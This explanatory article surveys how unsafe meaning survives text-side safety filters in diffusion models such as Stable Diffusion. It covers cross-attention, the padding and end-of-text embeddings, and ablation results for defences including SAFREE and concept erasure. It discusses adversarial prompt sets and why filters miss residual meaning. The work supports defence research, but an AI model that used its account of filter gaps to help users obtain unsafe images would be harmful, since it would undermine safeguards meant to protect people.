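# Cross-attention as a channel for unsafe content in text-to-image diffusion models

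## How does a written prompt steer the making of an image?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, with a numerical version of the prompt guiding each step. Stable Diffusion, first released publicly in 2022, is the best-known model of this kind, and most experiments on unsafe images have used versions 1.4 and 1.5.

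Developers train these models on very large collections of web images, so the models can produce sexual, violent or otherwise harmful pictures. *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found harmful elements in up to 18.92% of Stable Diffusion's outputs. Many safeguards act on the text by blocking the prompt, rewriting it or altering its numerical representation. *DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) argues that this may not be enough, because unsafe meaning that survives these safeguards can still reach the image through the network's cross-attention layers, step after step. Judging that claim requires knowing how the model uses text to form an image.

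### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion follows a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Most of the data in a digital image describes detail that people cannot perceive, and a diffusion model that works on pixels spends much of its computation on that detail. Rombach and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses a picture and a decoder network that restores it. For their text-to-image model, the encoder reduced a picture of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, arranged as 32 by 32 by 4. All the denoising happens in this compressed form, called the latent.

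A second network, usually a U-Net, does the denoising. A U-Net shrinks the spatial grid in stages and then enlarges it again. In training, the developers take the latent of a captioned picture, add a known amount of random noise and have the network predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the caption. The training loss is the squared difference between the true and the predicted noise. Rombach and colleagues trained a 1.45-billion-parameter text-to-image model this way on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web.

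A text encoder splits the caption or prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and produces one vector per token position. The sequence of these vectors is the text embedding. Rombach and colleagues trained their own encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion uses one from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. A token's vector can include information from other tokens. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", where the vector for "cat" takes in information from "blue" during encoding. The end-of-text and padding embeddings, which occupy the positions after the last word, can also carry meaning from the prompt. SDXL, a successor to the earlier Stable Diffusion versions, has a second text encoder and a U-Net three times larger (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023).

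To make a new picture, the program draws a latent $z_T$ of pure random noise and then repeats one operation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write it as

$$z_{t-1} = \mathcal{F}\big(z_t,\ \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, E(c)),\ t\big)$$

Here $E(c)$ is the text embedding of the prompt $c$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoising network's prediction of the noise, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the sampling rule that removes part of that noise. Each pass is one denoising step, which changes the latent but not the text embedding. Chefer and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion with 50 steps, and Rombach and colleagues used 200 or 250 for their own model. After the last step, the decoder turns $z_0$ into pixels.

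### Cross-attention

In the models just described, the text enters the denoising network through cross-attention. A cross-attention layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The layer computes the queries $Q$ by multiplying the features at each image position by a learned matrix. It computes the keys $K$ and the values $V$ from the text embedding, using two other learned matrices. The dot product of a query and a key measures how well the image position and the token match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps these products in a moderate range, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Each token then contributes its value, scaled by its weight.

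In a made-up example of the arithmetic, one image position has the query (2, 0, 1, 0), so $d = 4$ and $\sqrt{d} = 2$. The prompt is "a red apple", which has three tokens.

| Token | Key | Query times key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| red | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| apple | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 0, 2, 1) |

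The weights are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, each divided by their sum, 11.11. The output is the weighted average of the three values, (0.09, 0.49, 1.33, 0.67). The layer then adds this output to the features at that position. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule as $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + A_\ell V_\ell$, where $h_\ell$ stands for the image features at layer $\ell$, $A_\ell$ for the weights and $V_\ell$ for the values. If the features were (1, 0, −1, 0.5) before, they are (1.09, 0.49, 0.33, 1.17) afterwards. They have moved towards "apple" and, to a lesser extent, towards "red", and the next layer takes the new features as its input.

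The weights must add up to one, so removing a token redistributes its weight among whatever remains in the embedding. Without "apple" (and with the other two vectors unchanged), the weight of "red" rises from 0.245 to 0.731, and its contribution to the second number rises from 0.49 to 1.46. The shift is probably smaller in a real model, since Stable Diffusion consistently gives a high weight to the marker that opens the text, as Chefer and colleagues observed.

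Real layers carry out this calculation for every image position at once. In Stable Diffusion, the positions form square grids of 64, 32, 16 or 8 a side. Each layer also runs the calculation several times in parallel, in attention heads that have different learned matrices. The layer's output is the sum of the heads' contributions, so a defender can weaken one head's contribution and leave the rest alone.

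In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) intervened on the attention weights in Imagen, a Google model, and showed that the weights shape the picture. When they changed a word in the prompt but imposed the attention weights from the original run, the new picture kept the old composition. Without the old weights, the same random seed gave quite a different layout. In one case they replaced "bicycle" with "car" and kept the old weights through all the steps, and the result was still a bicycle. Multiplying a single word's weights by a factor between −2 and 2 strengthened or weakened that word's effect, such as how fluffy a ball looked. Their evidence is example pictures rather than counts, but the direction of cause is clear enough. Chefer and colleagues found that subjects were missing from Stable Diffusion's pictures when no image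 position gave the corresponding token much weight. By adjusting the latent so that at least one position did, they could often bring the missing subject back.

The denoising network also contains self-attention layers, which use the same formula as cross-attention but take their queries, keys and values all from the image features. Each image position therefore uses information from other positions, and the text has no direct influence. Self-attention can spread content that cross-attention has already added to the latent and make it consistent across the image. A safeguard that cuts the link to the text at a late step does not remove this content. Some newer models, such as FLUX.1, combine self-attention and cross-attention into joint attention, where text and image tokens attend to one another in a single sequence.

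### Accumulation and guidance

One cross-attention layer changes the features only a little, but its effect grows because each step feeds into the next. The altered features change the noise prediction, which changes the latent, and the network computes the next step's queries from that latent. An image position that has begun to resemble an apple will therefore tend to match the key for "apple" better at the next step and take more from its value. The text's influence varies over the run, and Chefer and colleagues report that an object does not appear at all if its token's weight stays too low in the early steps. Tan and colleagues describe a similar process for unsafe content, in which leftover unsafe components of the text embedding gradually steer the latent features over many iterations. This mechanism is plausible, but experiments are needed to show how much harm a weak remnant does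 in practice.

A technique that nearly all text-to-image systems use makes the text's influence larger still. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by replacing the condition at random with an empty token during training. At every sampling step they then ran both predictions and combined them:

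$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z, c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

With $s = 1 + w$, the same formula becomes $\epsilon_\theta(z) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z)]$. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and $s$ multiplies it. Suppose the network predicts 0.15 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.20 with it. The result is 0.20 at $s = 1$, which means no guidance, and 0.65 at $s = 10$.

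Rombach and colleagues used a scale of 10 for their sample pictures from users' prompts. For a benchmark on everyday captions they used 1.5, and even this mild setting cut the FID, an error measure for image quality explained below, from 23.31 to 12.63. Higher guidance also makes the pictures for one prompt more alike. The multiplication applies regardless of content, which is important for safety. If a text-side safeguard has removed most of an unsafe meaning but a remnant still shifts the noise prediction, guidance enlarges that shift by the same factor as the shift towards everything the user legitimately asked for.

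### Where a safeguard can act

A defence can act at four points in the pipeline. The earliest is the prompt, which a classifier can refuse or a language model can rewrite. These filters take little compute and don't need access to the model's internals, but they can lose what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues show an example in which a rewriter changed a prompt about an artist bathing in a mountain hot spring into one about a fully clothed person taking pictures.

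The next point of intervention is the text embedding. SAFREE projects token vectors away from a region of the embedding space defined by unsafe keywords, and SafeRedir moves the vectors of unsafe prompts towards safe regions. Other methods retrain the text encoder. All of these methods, like the prompt filters, are text-side interventions, and they cannot intervene further once the embedding has entered the denoising network.

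A visual-stage intervention acts during generation on the denoising network's features, its noise prediction or the latent. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), for example, adds a guidance term that pushes the noise prediction away from unsafe concepts. Concept erasure instead changes the network's weights beforehand, so that the model becomes unable or unlikely to depict a chosen concept. ESD does this by further training, UCE by using a closed-form solution to rewrite the matrices that produce the keys and values, and SafeGen by editing the self-attention layers without reference to text.

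Last, a classifier can inspect the finished image and withhold it if it appears unsafe, as the safety checker released with Stable Diffusion does. Unlike the earlier safeguards, it checks the actual image. But the model remains fully capable of generating unsafe images, as Tan and colleagues point out about external filters in general, and anyone running a model with openly published weights can leave the checker out.

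### Measures, test sets and automatic judges

Two numbers describe how well a defence works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of generated images that a detector judges unsafe. The defence success rate (DSR) compares the defended model with the undefended one:

$$\mathrm{DSR} = \frac{N_b - N_d}{N_b} \times 100\%$$

$N_b$ is the number of unsafe images before the defence and $N_d$ is the number after it. A DSR of 100% means no unsafe images remain, and 0% means their number did not change. The value is negative when the defended model produces more unsafe images than the original. With 73 unsafe images before the defence and 82 after it, the DSR is (73 − 82)/73, or −12.33%.

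Defences can make a model produce more unsafe images. Tan and colleagues tested several on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (a 2022 model) and measured a DSR of −12.33% for ESD and −37.64% for SafeGen on sexual prompts from a standard test set, and −4.35% for UCE on a set of adversarial prompts. They doubted their automatic judge, so they inspected samples behind the negative scores by hand and found 45 of 68 unsafe for ESD, 12 of 20 for UCE and 20 of 36 for SafeGen. They conclude that the negative values are real, but the check supports this only partly. Between a third and nearly half of the inspected images were not unsafe, so the size of the effect, and perhaps in some cases its sign, remains doubtful. Zhang and colleagues, at another laboratory, found a similar effect. They counted 586 detections of nudity for the undefended Stable Diffusion 2.1 (also from 2022) and 838 after one of the baseline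 defences was applied.

When the prompts and judge are the same, DSR equals one minus the ratio of the ASR after the defence to the ASR before it. Using this conversion to compare results across papers can mislead. Huang and colleagues found that ESD lowered the ASR for nudity from 0.45 to 0.39 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, which corresponds to a DSR of about +13%. Tan and colleagues' figure for ESD, on the same family of prompts, is almost the same size but negative. They used a different model version, sample of prompts and judge, and they had ESD erase seven concepts at once. DSR is also unstable when the ASR before the defence is low. For violence, the same undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an ASR of only 0.13 on these prompts, so in a set of a hundred images, a different result for one image changes the DSR by nearly eight points.

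A model that returned a grey square for every prompt would have a perfect DSR, so researchers also measure what a defence does to harmless requests. The CLIP score gives the cosine similarity between CLIP's representation of the prompt and its representation of the picture, usually multiplied by 100; higher is better, and undefended Stable Diffusion models score about 31 on everyday captions. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images through the statistics of their features in an image-recognition network:

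$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features for the reference images ($r$) and the generated images ($g$). A lower FID is better. FID values from different papers are not comparable. Stable Diffusion 2.1 without any defence has an FID of 68.70 in Huang and colleagues' tests, which use 1,000 captions from the COCO collection of everyday photographs, and 14.87 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which use 30,000 COCO captions. Tan and colleagues compare a model's pictures before and after the defence, so their FID measures how much the defence has changed harmless pictures, not how realistic they are.

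The most common source of unsafe prompts is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a public set of prompts from real users in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. Tan and colleagues drew 200 prompts from each category. For adversarial prompts, which are written or optimised to obtain unsafe images despite safeguards, they used four other sets: SneakyPrompt (181 prompts), Ring-A-Bell (200), MMA-Diffusion (200) and P4D (151). Huang and colleagues add a set of visual synonyms, meaning harmless wording whose typical image resembles prohibited content.

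The results depend on automatic checks because nobody looks at all these pictures. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Huang and colleagues count an image as unsafe when NudeNet's confidence exceeds 0.5. For violence, they use a CLIP-based classifier with the same threshold. Tan and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that takes images and text. Many papers use an older classifier, Q16, but Alam and colleagues dropped it because of evidence that it is unreliable, and combined NudeNet with the newer LLaVA-Guard.

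Three annotators also labelled 250 images to check this combination of judges, and the judges' verdicts matched the majority vote with an F1 score of 0.87 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The judges flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. They did worst on violence, with an F1 of 0.82 and 17% missed. At a similar false-alarm rate, a judge would give an ASR of about 0.10 to a model that produced no unsafe images. A gap of a few hundredths between two strong defences can therefore come from the judge's errors as easily as from a real difference between the defences.

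## Why can unsafe meaning survive text filtering?

A text filter can remove an unsafe word from the prompt before the text encoder runs. The text embedding then contains nothing from that word, but the remaining words may still imply the same concept. A filter can also work on the text embedding itself, but by then the encoder has mixed the word's meaning into the vectors at other positions, and deleting the word's own vector doesn't undo that. Residual unsafe semantics is unsafe meaning that remains in the text embedding after a text-side intervention.

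### How the encoder spreads a word's meaning

The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion first looks up a vector for each token, and a given token gets the same vector in every prompt. The vectors then pass through a stack of self-attention layers that work on the text rather than the image features. From the second layer on, each layer mixes vectors that already combine information from several tokens, so by the last layer a word's meaning may have reached a later position by many routes.

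*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) explains that two features of this encoder determine where the meaning goes. A causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so a word affects the vectors after it but not those before it. The encoder also lacks a padding mask, which would exclude the filler positions from the calculation, so the padding picks up meaning from the words. Stable Diffusion always fills 77 positions, so a prompt of six short words leaves about 70 vectors after the last word, and any of them can contain part of the prompt's meaning.

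OpenAI trained CLIP by matching each picture with only one vector from its caption, the one at the end-of-text marker, so the encoder learned to summarise the whole text there. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts by repeating this marker, so the denoising network receives dozens of nearly identical copies of the summary, as Kim and No (2026) point out in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*. This summary alone can be enough to produce a recognisable picture. In *STEDiff*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept only one end-of-text embedding from the prompt "a man riding a bicycle" and still got a picture similar to the one from the full prompt. They also found that later copies become less similar to the first, more quickly for prompts with several subjects than for simple ones.

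A made-up calculation shows what this means for a filter. Suppose a cross-attention layer gives weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to an unsafe word, the word after it and the end-of-text embedding. The unsafe word's value has a component of 1 along some unsafe direction. The other two values have a component of 0.3 each, which they took up inside the encoder. The unsafe component of the layer's output is

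$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.44$$

A filter that sets the first value to zero removes 0.20 of the unsafe component and leaves 0.24, or 55% of the original, even though it correctly found the worst vector. If the filter drops the position instead, the two remaining positions get a weight of 0.5 each, and the result is 0.30, or 68% of the original. In a real model, the remainder depends on how much meaning the later vectors took up and how much weight they receive, so it has to be measured experimentally.

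### Silencing the end-of-text embeddings

In *TRCE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. They used a one-line prompt for a photo of a man or woman without clothes, in which no single word names nudity. They left the text embedding unchanged and set the cross-attention weights of a growing number of end-of-text embeddings to zero. When all of these weights were zero, the pictures still showed a man or a woman, but dressed. The nudity returned when only one or two of the end-of-text embeddings were left active.

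The vector for "clothes" comes after "without", so the causal mask allowed it to absorb the negation. It evidently didn't absorb enough, because the words alone produced clothed people. The combined meaning was in the end-of-text embeddings. In the calculation above, wiping one of the two remaining values would halve what is left, but here one or two of about 70 end-of-text positions were enough to restore the concept. Guidance and the accumulation of small effects over the denoising steps might explain this, though the experiment doesn't separate these causes. A filter that cleans most of the copies but misses a few may therefore have very little effect.

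This experiment covers one simple type of prompt, and its results are example pictures. Chen and colleagues also have counts that support the same conclusion. The first stage of their erasure method rewrites the matrices that produce the keys and values, so that vectors from unsafe prompts give the same results as vectors from matching safe prompts. They could fit this edit to the vectors of the unsafe keywords, the end-of-text embedding, or both. The table gives the ASR on the 931 I2P prompts labeled "sexual" and the average ASR over four sets of adversarial prompts. The undefended average is calculated from the four separate rates in the paper.

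| Vectors used for the edit (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | ASR, I2P | ASR, adversarial | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 34.69% | 70.06% | – | 30.97 |
| Unsafe keywords | 22.8% | 53.09% | 11.32 | 30.71 |
| End-of-text | 5.05% | 9.79% | 11.94 | 30.69 |
| Both | 6.34% | 10.27% | 12.34 | 30.35 |

About three quarters of the successful adversarial prompts still worked after editing by keyword, compared with about one in seven after editing by the end-of-text embedding. The two edits reduced image quality by nearly the same amount. Adding the keywords to the end-of-text edit did not improve the result. The number of synonyms also mattered. The edits in the table used 20 synonyms for the unsafe concept. With only one, the end-of-text edit left an attack success rate of 19.87% on I2P and 57.38% on the adversarial sets, about as bad as the keyword edit. The end-of-text embedding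 differs from prompt to prompt, so an edit has to cover many ways of expressing the concept.

### What the padding contains depends on the model

Yu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about padding. They masked parts of Stable Diffusion's text embedding and compared the resulting pictures. Masking any single word's vector left the overall content intact, and the only indispensable single vector was the one for the start-of-text marker. Masking all the word vectors changed the picture a great deal, whereas masking an equal number of padding vectors changed almost nothing. They conclude that the words carry the content and that the padding carries less information, mainly about style. In support, they transferred a style by joining the word vectors of one prompt to the padding vectors of another.

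For a short prompt, however, an equal number of padding vectors is only a small part of the padding. If the others are near copies, masking a few should make little difference, whatever they contain. Similarly, silencing most of the end-of-text embeddings failed to remove nudity in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The comparison therefore shows that individual padding vectors are dispensable, not that the padding as a whole is unimportant. Single words were also found to be dispensable, so a filter that deletes one word's vector may leave the unsafe meaning in place.

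To study memorisation, Kim and No replaced whole groups of vectors with zeros. Their main test used 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a particular training picture almost exactly, whatever the random seed. They compared the picture from each altered embedding with the original picture using SSCD, a copy-detection score on which anything above 0.5 counts as a copy.

| Change to the text embedding (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | SSCD |
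|---|---|
| Blank the first end-of-text embedding, keep words and padding | 0.95 |
| Replace words and padding with copies of the end-of-text embedding | 0.49 |
| Blank the words, keep end-of-text and padding | 0.42 |
| Blank the padding, keep words and end-of-text | 0.07 |
| Blank end-of-text and padding, keep the words | 0.04 |

Blanking the original summary, the first end-of-text embedding, had almost no effect while its copies in the padding remained, but blanking the copies destroyed the likeness even with every word still in place. This is the clearest evidence that padding matters in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but two things limit what it implies for unsafe content. First, the network was not trained on rows of zeros, so the zeros themselves may have caused some of the damage. Second, SSCD detects copies of one particular picture, and the new pictures still fitted the prompt fairly well.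 Their CLIP score was 29 with the padding blank, against 32 with only the first end-of-text embedding blank. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, blanking 70% of the padding lowered the CLIP score only from 35 to 34. The details that make a picture an exact copy may depend on the padding much more than the general subject does.

Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, avoided the problem that zeros cause by using "clean" vectors as replacements, which they made by encoding a prompt that consisted only of padding. The network therefore received the kind of input it was trained on. They tested six models with 500 prompts and ten random seeds each, once replacing the padding with clean vectors and once replacing the words.

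The results divide by how developers trained the text encoder. In two of the models, the developers had trained or adapted the encoder for image generation: the original latent diffusion model of Rombach and colleagues, and a U-Net connected to the language model LLaMA. There, the padding by itself gave pictures that matched the prompt. In the LLaMA model, most of the meaning was close to the words. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 30, the next fifth 23 and the one after that 17. In Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL and FLUX.1, the developers had left a ready-made encoder unchanged. In these models, the padding by itself gave pictures with hardly any relation to the prompt. (In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the padding can still pick up information later, during denoising, because joint attention changes the text vectors as well.)

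Kim and No's result is a counterexample to the general rule that an unchanged encoder leaves the padding empty, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an unchanged encoder and meaningful padding. They present it as a refutation of Toker and colleagues' finding, but the two experiments are easier to reconcile than that suggests. Toker and colleagues did not test version 1.4, and by Kim and No's account, version 2.1 uses a neutral padding token instead of repeating the end-of-text marker.

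Even when the padding is empty, the meaning isn't confined to the words. Toker and colleagues kept only the end-of-text embedding, which belongs to no word, and replaced everything else with clean padding. The resulting images matched the prompt nearly as well as those made with the full prompt, with CLIP scores of 31 against 33 in Stable Diffusion 2 and 30 against 34 in SDXL. A filter for these models therefore has to clean the end-of-text embedding as well as the words, and a filter for Stable Diffusion 1.4 also has to clean the dozens of copies of that embedding.

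### Newer models need less context

In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested whether image models depend on the encoder to work out what a prompt means as a whole. They used Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein-4B, which denoise with transformers rather than U-Nets. They replaced each token's vector with the average of its vectors from unrelated sentences in which the same word stood at the same position. The average preserves the word's meaning and position but contains nothing from the rest of the prompt. They also replaced the padding with the embedding of an empty text, so that it contained nothing from the prompt either.

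Stripping the embeddings hardly worsened the pictures. For most models and test sets, an automatic judge, Gemma-3, rated the picture from the stripped embedding at least equal to the one from the full embedding in 65% or more of cases. As a baseline, it rated the picture from the full embedding at least equal to the one from the stripped embedding in 70% to 90% of cases. In a user study, people saw no clear advantage for either in 63% of cases on one test set and 60% on another. The rate for stripped embeddings fell to between 24% and 37% when the picture had to contain lettering, and to between 41.5% and 57.0% on very long prompts.

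The denoising network in these newer models can therefore combine words itself, so a meaning that depends on several words need not come from the encoder. This is consistent with the experiments on older models. The same procedure almost completely failed on those, with success rates of 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for SDXL, as one would expect if they rely on the end-of-text summary, which the procedure removes. Spingarn and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture. To check this, they compared a transformer with a U-Net on a synthetic task. The success rates were 67.56% for the transformer and 26.27% for the U-Net even though both used the same T5 text encoder, so the encoder is not the whole explanation.

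The newer models can do without context, but the study does not show that they ignore it when they have it. If a filter deletes an unsafe word's vector but leaves later vectors that absorbed its meaning, a FLUX model may well use what remains. The study included no unsafe prompts, so its results don't settle this question. Its main lesson for filters is that even if they removed every trace of context from the text embedding, such a model could still combine individually harmless words like "without" and "clothes".

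### SAFREE: projecting tokens away from unsafe concepts

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, try to remove unsafe meaning from the text embedding without retraining anything. The user supplies a list of unsafe keywords. Their embeddings become the columns of a matrix $C$, and every weighted combination of these columns belongs to the unsafe subspace. The matrix

$$P_C = C\,(C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top$$

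projects any vector onto this subspace. Multiplying by $I - P_C$ does the opposite and retains only the part of the vector at right angles to the subspace.

SAFREE then looks for the tokens responsible. For each token $i$, it averages the vectors of all the other tokens and measures the length of the safe part of this average:

$$d_i = \left\| (I - P_C)\,\bar{p}_{\setminus i} \right\|$$

If removing a token makes the safe part unusually long, that token was probably pulling the prompt towards the unsafe subspace. SAFREE flags the token when $d_i$ is more than 1% above the mean of the other tokens' distances.

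Suppose vectors have just two numbers and the first measures unsafe content. Three tokens have the vectors (0.1, 1.0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Leaving out each token in turn and averaging the other two vectors gives safe parts (the second number) of 0.50, 0.95 and 0.55. The middle token's 0.95 is far above the mean of the other two safe parts, 0.525, so SAFREE flags that token but not its neighbours.

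The next step replaces each flagged token's vector $p$ with

$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_I\,(I - P_C)\,p$$

The factor $I - P_C$ removes the unsafe part. $P_I$ then projects the result onto the space spanned by the averages $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$, so that the new vector still resembles something from this prompt. In the example, the middle token becomes (0, 0.1), but its neighbours keep their unsafe components of 0.1 because SAFREE changes only flagged tokens. The measurement $d_i$, at least as Yoon and colleagues describe it, can also understate how much a token matters, because leaving the token out of the average doesn't undo what the later vectors took from it in the encoder.

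A further rule, which Yoon and colleagues call self-validating filtering, limits how long the filtered embedding is in use. It applies while the step number $t$ is no higher than the rounded value of

$$t' = 10 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\big)$$

and the original embedding applies at all other steps. The sigmoid of a number between 0 and 2 is between 0.5 and 0.88, so the threshold is always between 5 and 9. Even for a plainly unsafe prompt, then, the formula leaves most of a 50-step run to the original embedding, with its unsafe meaning intact. The aim is to preserve the quality of harmless pictures.

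The last component, latent re-attention, intervenes at the visual stage by changing features inside the denoising network. SAFREE computes these features with both the original and the filtered embedding, then applies a Fourier transform to separate broad shapes and colours (low frequencies) from fine detail (high frequencies). It then multiplies some of the low-frequency components by a factor below 1. The paper's formula selects the components that are larger with the filtered embedding than with the original one, but its text describes the reverse, so it is unclear which components the method weakens.

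To find out what each part contributes, Yoon and colleagues added the parts one at a time to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of adversarial prompts designed to produce nudity.

| Components in use | ASR, P4D | ASR, MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 0.987 | 0.957 | – | 31.3 |
| Flagged tokens replaced with empty-text vectors | 0.430 | 0.512 | 37.6 | 30.9 |
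| Flagged tokens projected | 0.417 | 0.597 | 36.5 | 31.1 |
| Projection and self-validating filtering | 0.461 | 0.598 | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Projection, self-validating filtering and latent re-attention | 0.384 | 0.585 | 36.4 | 31.1 |

The row with empty-text vectors is the most informative about residual unsafe semantics, because nothing remained of the flagged tokens and 43% of the prompts in one set and 51% in the other still produced nudity. The selection may have missed some of the tokens responsible, the unflagged vectors may together have carried enough of the meaning, or both. The ablation doesn't show which. Latent re-attention lowered the ASR by 0.077 on P4D but by only 0.013 on MMA-Diffusion, so this correction inside the network did not make up for what the text stage had missed.

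SAFREE did better on other prompts. Yoon and colleagues report that the full method lowered the ASR from 0.178 to 0.034 on I2P and from 0.831 to 0.114 on Ring-A-Bell, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Chen and colleagues tested it on the same model, the ASR fell from 84.00% to 50.00% on P4D and from 79.00% to 44.60% on MMA-Diffusion. Across both laboratories' tests, between 39% and 61% of the successful prompts in these two sets still worked. The laboratories disagree about how much SAFREE lowers the CLIP score. Yoon and colleagues found almost no change, from 31.3 to 31.1, but Chen and colleagues measured a fall from 30.97 to 26.79, which would mean that pictures matched harmless prompts noticeably less well.

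### Redirecting the embedding and retraining the encoder

SAFREE computes its correction from a list of keywords using a fixed formula, while SafeRedir, a more recent method, uses a trained network. A classifier takes the text embedding and the current latent and predicts whether the image will contain unsafe content. If so, a second network computes a shift for each token's vector, a mask that selects which tokens to move, and a scale that sets how far they move. The shifted vectors should lie in a region of the embedding space of safe prompts with otherwise similar content.

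This has an advantage over projection when a concept has no keyword, since the classifier can learn from whole prompts and from the forming image. But the repair still goes through the text embedding. A token outside the mask keeps any meaning it absorbed from neighbouring tokens, and the shift does not directly remove unsafe content that earlier steps added to the latent. Tan and colleagues, who compare their method with SafeRedir, added a second stage inside the denoising network to handle meaning that remains after the text stage.

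Both SAFREE and SafeRedir repair an embedding after the encoder has spread the meaning through it. AdvUnlearn, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), changes the encoder itself. Ordinary concept erasure trains a model on a few phrases for the unwanted concept, and an unusual phrasing can then bring the concept back. AdvUnlearn looks for such failures during training. In outline, it solves

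$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c^*) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta), \qquad c^* = \arg\min_{c'\ \text{near}\ c}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta, c')$$

where $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights and $c$ for a prompt that names the concept. The right-hand part searches for a slightly altered version $c^*$ that makes the concept return. The left-hand part then adjusts the encoder so that even $c^*$ fails. The term $\ell_{\text{retain}}$ penalises changes to the model's predictions for harmless prompts, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training alternates between the search and the adjustment.

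Zhang, Chen and colleagues also considered training the U-Net this way, but found that training the text encoder gave a better balance between robustness and image quality. Other diffusion models that use the same encoder can also adopt the retrained one. In principle, retraining the encoder deals with the spread of meaning at its source, because the encoder produces every vector in the sequence, including the end-of-text and padding embeddings. However, it protects only against the kinds of alteration that the search covers, and the U-Net can still draw the concept if an embedding expresses it. If the weights are openly published, a user can also put the original encoder back.

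## When and where does the prompt's meaning enter the image?

The denoising network receives the text embedding at every step, but the text's influence varies from step to step. Researchers have withheld the text for some steps and compared the resulting pictures, which gives an idea of how late a safeguard can act and still change what a picture depicts. Others have analysed the cross-attention layers to find which image positions draw on a token and what the token adds there.

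### Withholding the text for part of the run

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, wanted to save computation by skipping attention layers once they no longer mattered. They generated images from 1,000 COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 25 steps, and measured how much the cross-attention layers' output changed from one step to the next. The change approached zero within 5 to 10 steps. This alone doesn't show that the later steps don't need the text, because a layer that adds the same vector at every step still pushes the latent in that direction.

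They therefore also ran the model with the real text embedding up to a chosen step and an empty-text embedding after it, and then the reverse. The table gives the FID on COCO captions for 25-step runs that switched after step 10. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 both date from 2022.

| Model | Text in all steps | Text in steps 1–10 only | Text in steps 11–25 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.93 | 22.97 | 37.27 |
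| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 22.61 | 21.82 | 53.27 |
| SDXL | 24.63 | 23.20 | 108.68 |

Removing the text for the last 15 steps did no harm by this measure, but removing it for the first 10 did a great deal. The pattern was the same for three sampling rules. Three steps with text were too few for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (the FID rose to 29.28), but five were enough (20.86). Adding the text late did not always do so much harm, however. In a 100-step run, adding it after step 25 gave an FID of 26.41, compared with 22.20 for text throughout.

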